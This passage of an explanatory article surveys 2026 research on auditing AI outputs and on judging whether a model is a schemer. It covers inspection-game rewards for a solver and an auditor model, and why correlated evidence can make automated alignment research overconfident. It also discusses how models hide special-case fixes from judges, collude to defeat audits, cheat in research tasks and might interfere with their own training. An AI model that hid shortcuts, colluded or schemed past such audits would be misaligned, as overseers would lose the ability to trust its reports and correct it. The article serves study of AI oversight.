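Agarwal and colleagues add that the auditor may also be a trained model with its own incentives. Suppose it earns 4 points for each false report it catches and loses 1 point for each audit. Auditing is then worthwhile only while more than 25% of reports are false. The incentives balance when 25% of reports are false and the auditor checks 10% of all reports. Doubling the penalty for a caught false report to 20 points halves the audit rate to 5% but leaves the share of false reports at 25%, because that share depends only on the auditor's payoffs. This result is known in earlier work on inspection games as the paradox of penalties. Raising the auditor's reward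 for a catch to 9 points, by contrast, would lower the share of false reports to 11%. In laboratory experiments, harsher punishment reduced inspection, but it also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts.

Training may never reach this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training. They trained two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a single test to expose a bug or declined to object. In each of 80 rounds, an automatic controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently worked well on other problems. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses. With fixed rewards or no auditor, their share stayed between 59.8% and 62.2%.

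One of the fixed schemes failed as predicted. As the solver improved, the auditor found less to catch, and partway through training it was declining to object 99.7% of the time. Under the adaptive scheme, much of the improvement came from the solver learning when to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it would have skipped, it failed on 86% of them, compared with 58% of all problems. On a separate benchmark, it gave far fewer wrong answers than a solver trained with simple fixed rewards, but also solved fewer problems. The researchers ran each method only once, and they had unit tests to determine which programs were correct.

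For work without such tests, they propose sending a more reliable judge every report the auditor flags, along with a hidden random sample of those it passes, so that errors can still come to light even if the auditor never objects. The penalty needed to deter false reports depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the auditor flags nothing and the judge reviews 5% of reports. If the judge is always right, the penalty has to exceed 20 times the gain from a false report. If the judge catches half of the false reports and wrongly condemns a tenth of the honest ones, the penalty has to exceed 50 times the gain. If the judge never recognises special-case fixes as shortcuts, no penalty will deter a model from hiding them.

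Collusion would also defeat such schemes. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses audits to discourage agents from overstating their confidence to win work, but it leaves collusion to future research. Its guarantees also require that an agent's chance of being audited not depend on what it reports.

### Ten papers with one assumption

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine audits with many other kinds of evidence, and errors in that evidence can be correlated too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for the UK AI Security Institute in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and each generation helps to establish that the next is safe. This work produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't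 a schemer with a hidden goal. They argue that the estimate could be badly overconfident even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose the model has a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes 25% of the time. The model passes all ten tests.

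| Relation between the tests | Chance that a schemer passes all ten | Probability that the model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| One shared assumption, with a 10% chance of being wrong | 10% | 9% |
| All fooled by the same schemers | 25% | 20% |

In the middle row, a schemer passes every test if the assumption is wrong, and has a one-in-six chance of passing each test if the assumption is right. Each test on its own is as good as in the top row, but the probability of scheming is about 95,000 times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same assumption would leave that probability at 9%.

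Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation. Agents share training data and often weights, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Some of these links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not. Several findings can be jointly dependent even when no two are correlated. The links can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

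They expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested for scheming. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in AI safety research the next experiment might be the release of a dangerous model.

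Developers already make overall judgements of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

### Deciding when the correlation is unknown

The bottom row of the table shows the worst possible case, in which ten equally good tests are no more useful than one. This case is the basis for de Oliveira and colleagues' advice to use only the best source when choosing between two actions.

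De Oliveira and colleagues find that when there are more than two actions, using several sources can help, each for a different part of the decision. Suppose the health agency in their example also has a flu treatment, with payoffs that mirror those of the Covid treatment. Deciding both treatments by cough alone, or both by fever alone, guarantees an average payoff of 15. Using cough for the Covid treatment and fever for the flu treatment guarantees 17. When there are two possible states of the world, a decision-maker needs at most one fewer source than there are actions, however many sources are available. A developer choosing between no release, a limited release and a full release would therefore need at most two. One might be the best guide to whether a limited release is safe, and the other to whether a full release is.

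The developer still has to know which sources are best. Bowkis and colleagues warn that asking an agent to pick the key papers only shifts the developer's trust to the agent's choice. They suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a tool from safety engineering that maps how findings depend on shared assumptions. A developer who could put even a rough probability on each assumption would be in the position of the middle row and wouldn't have to assume the worst. However, a network can include only the assumptions that someone has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that existing methods for supervising capable AI systems don't solve the problem. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into deductive steps, whereas a safety assessment has to combine correlated probabilities.

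### Replies to the Institute's argument

The most direct reply is that much alignment research is easier to check than this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in small models. The researchers used benchmarks to measure whether each method worked, so the result didn't depend on fallible human judgement. For each problem, the best method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts.

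This is good evidence for problems that benchmarks measure well, and the researchers limit their claim to those. It doesn't show how to combine many such results into a judgement about a new model. The monitor that approved the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same kinds of cheating that the agents would. Carlsmith (2025) makes a broader case for optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, arguing that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But Carlsmith also thinks that some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

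In an online discussion of the Institute's paper, a verification engineer suggested that developers could at least measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover, but conceded that this wouldn't help them combine correlated evidence. Another participant compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage securities before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlations from years in which house prices only rose, and aggregating the same data better would probably not have revealed the mistake.

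A third participant doubted that overconfidence would be the main danger, arguing that people who know AI-written research contains hidden errors will give it less weight. On this view, the main harm would be lost productivity, with millions of papers counting for no more than thousands. Giving the papers less weight would help, but discounting each one separately doesn't account for an error they share. In the example of the ten tests, a sceptical reader might assume that a schemer passes each test half the time instead of a quarter of the time. If the reader still treated the tests as independent, they would calculate the probability of scheming as about 0.1%, when the shared assumption alone makes it 9%.
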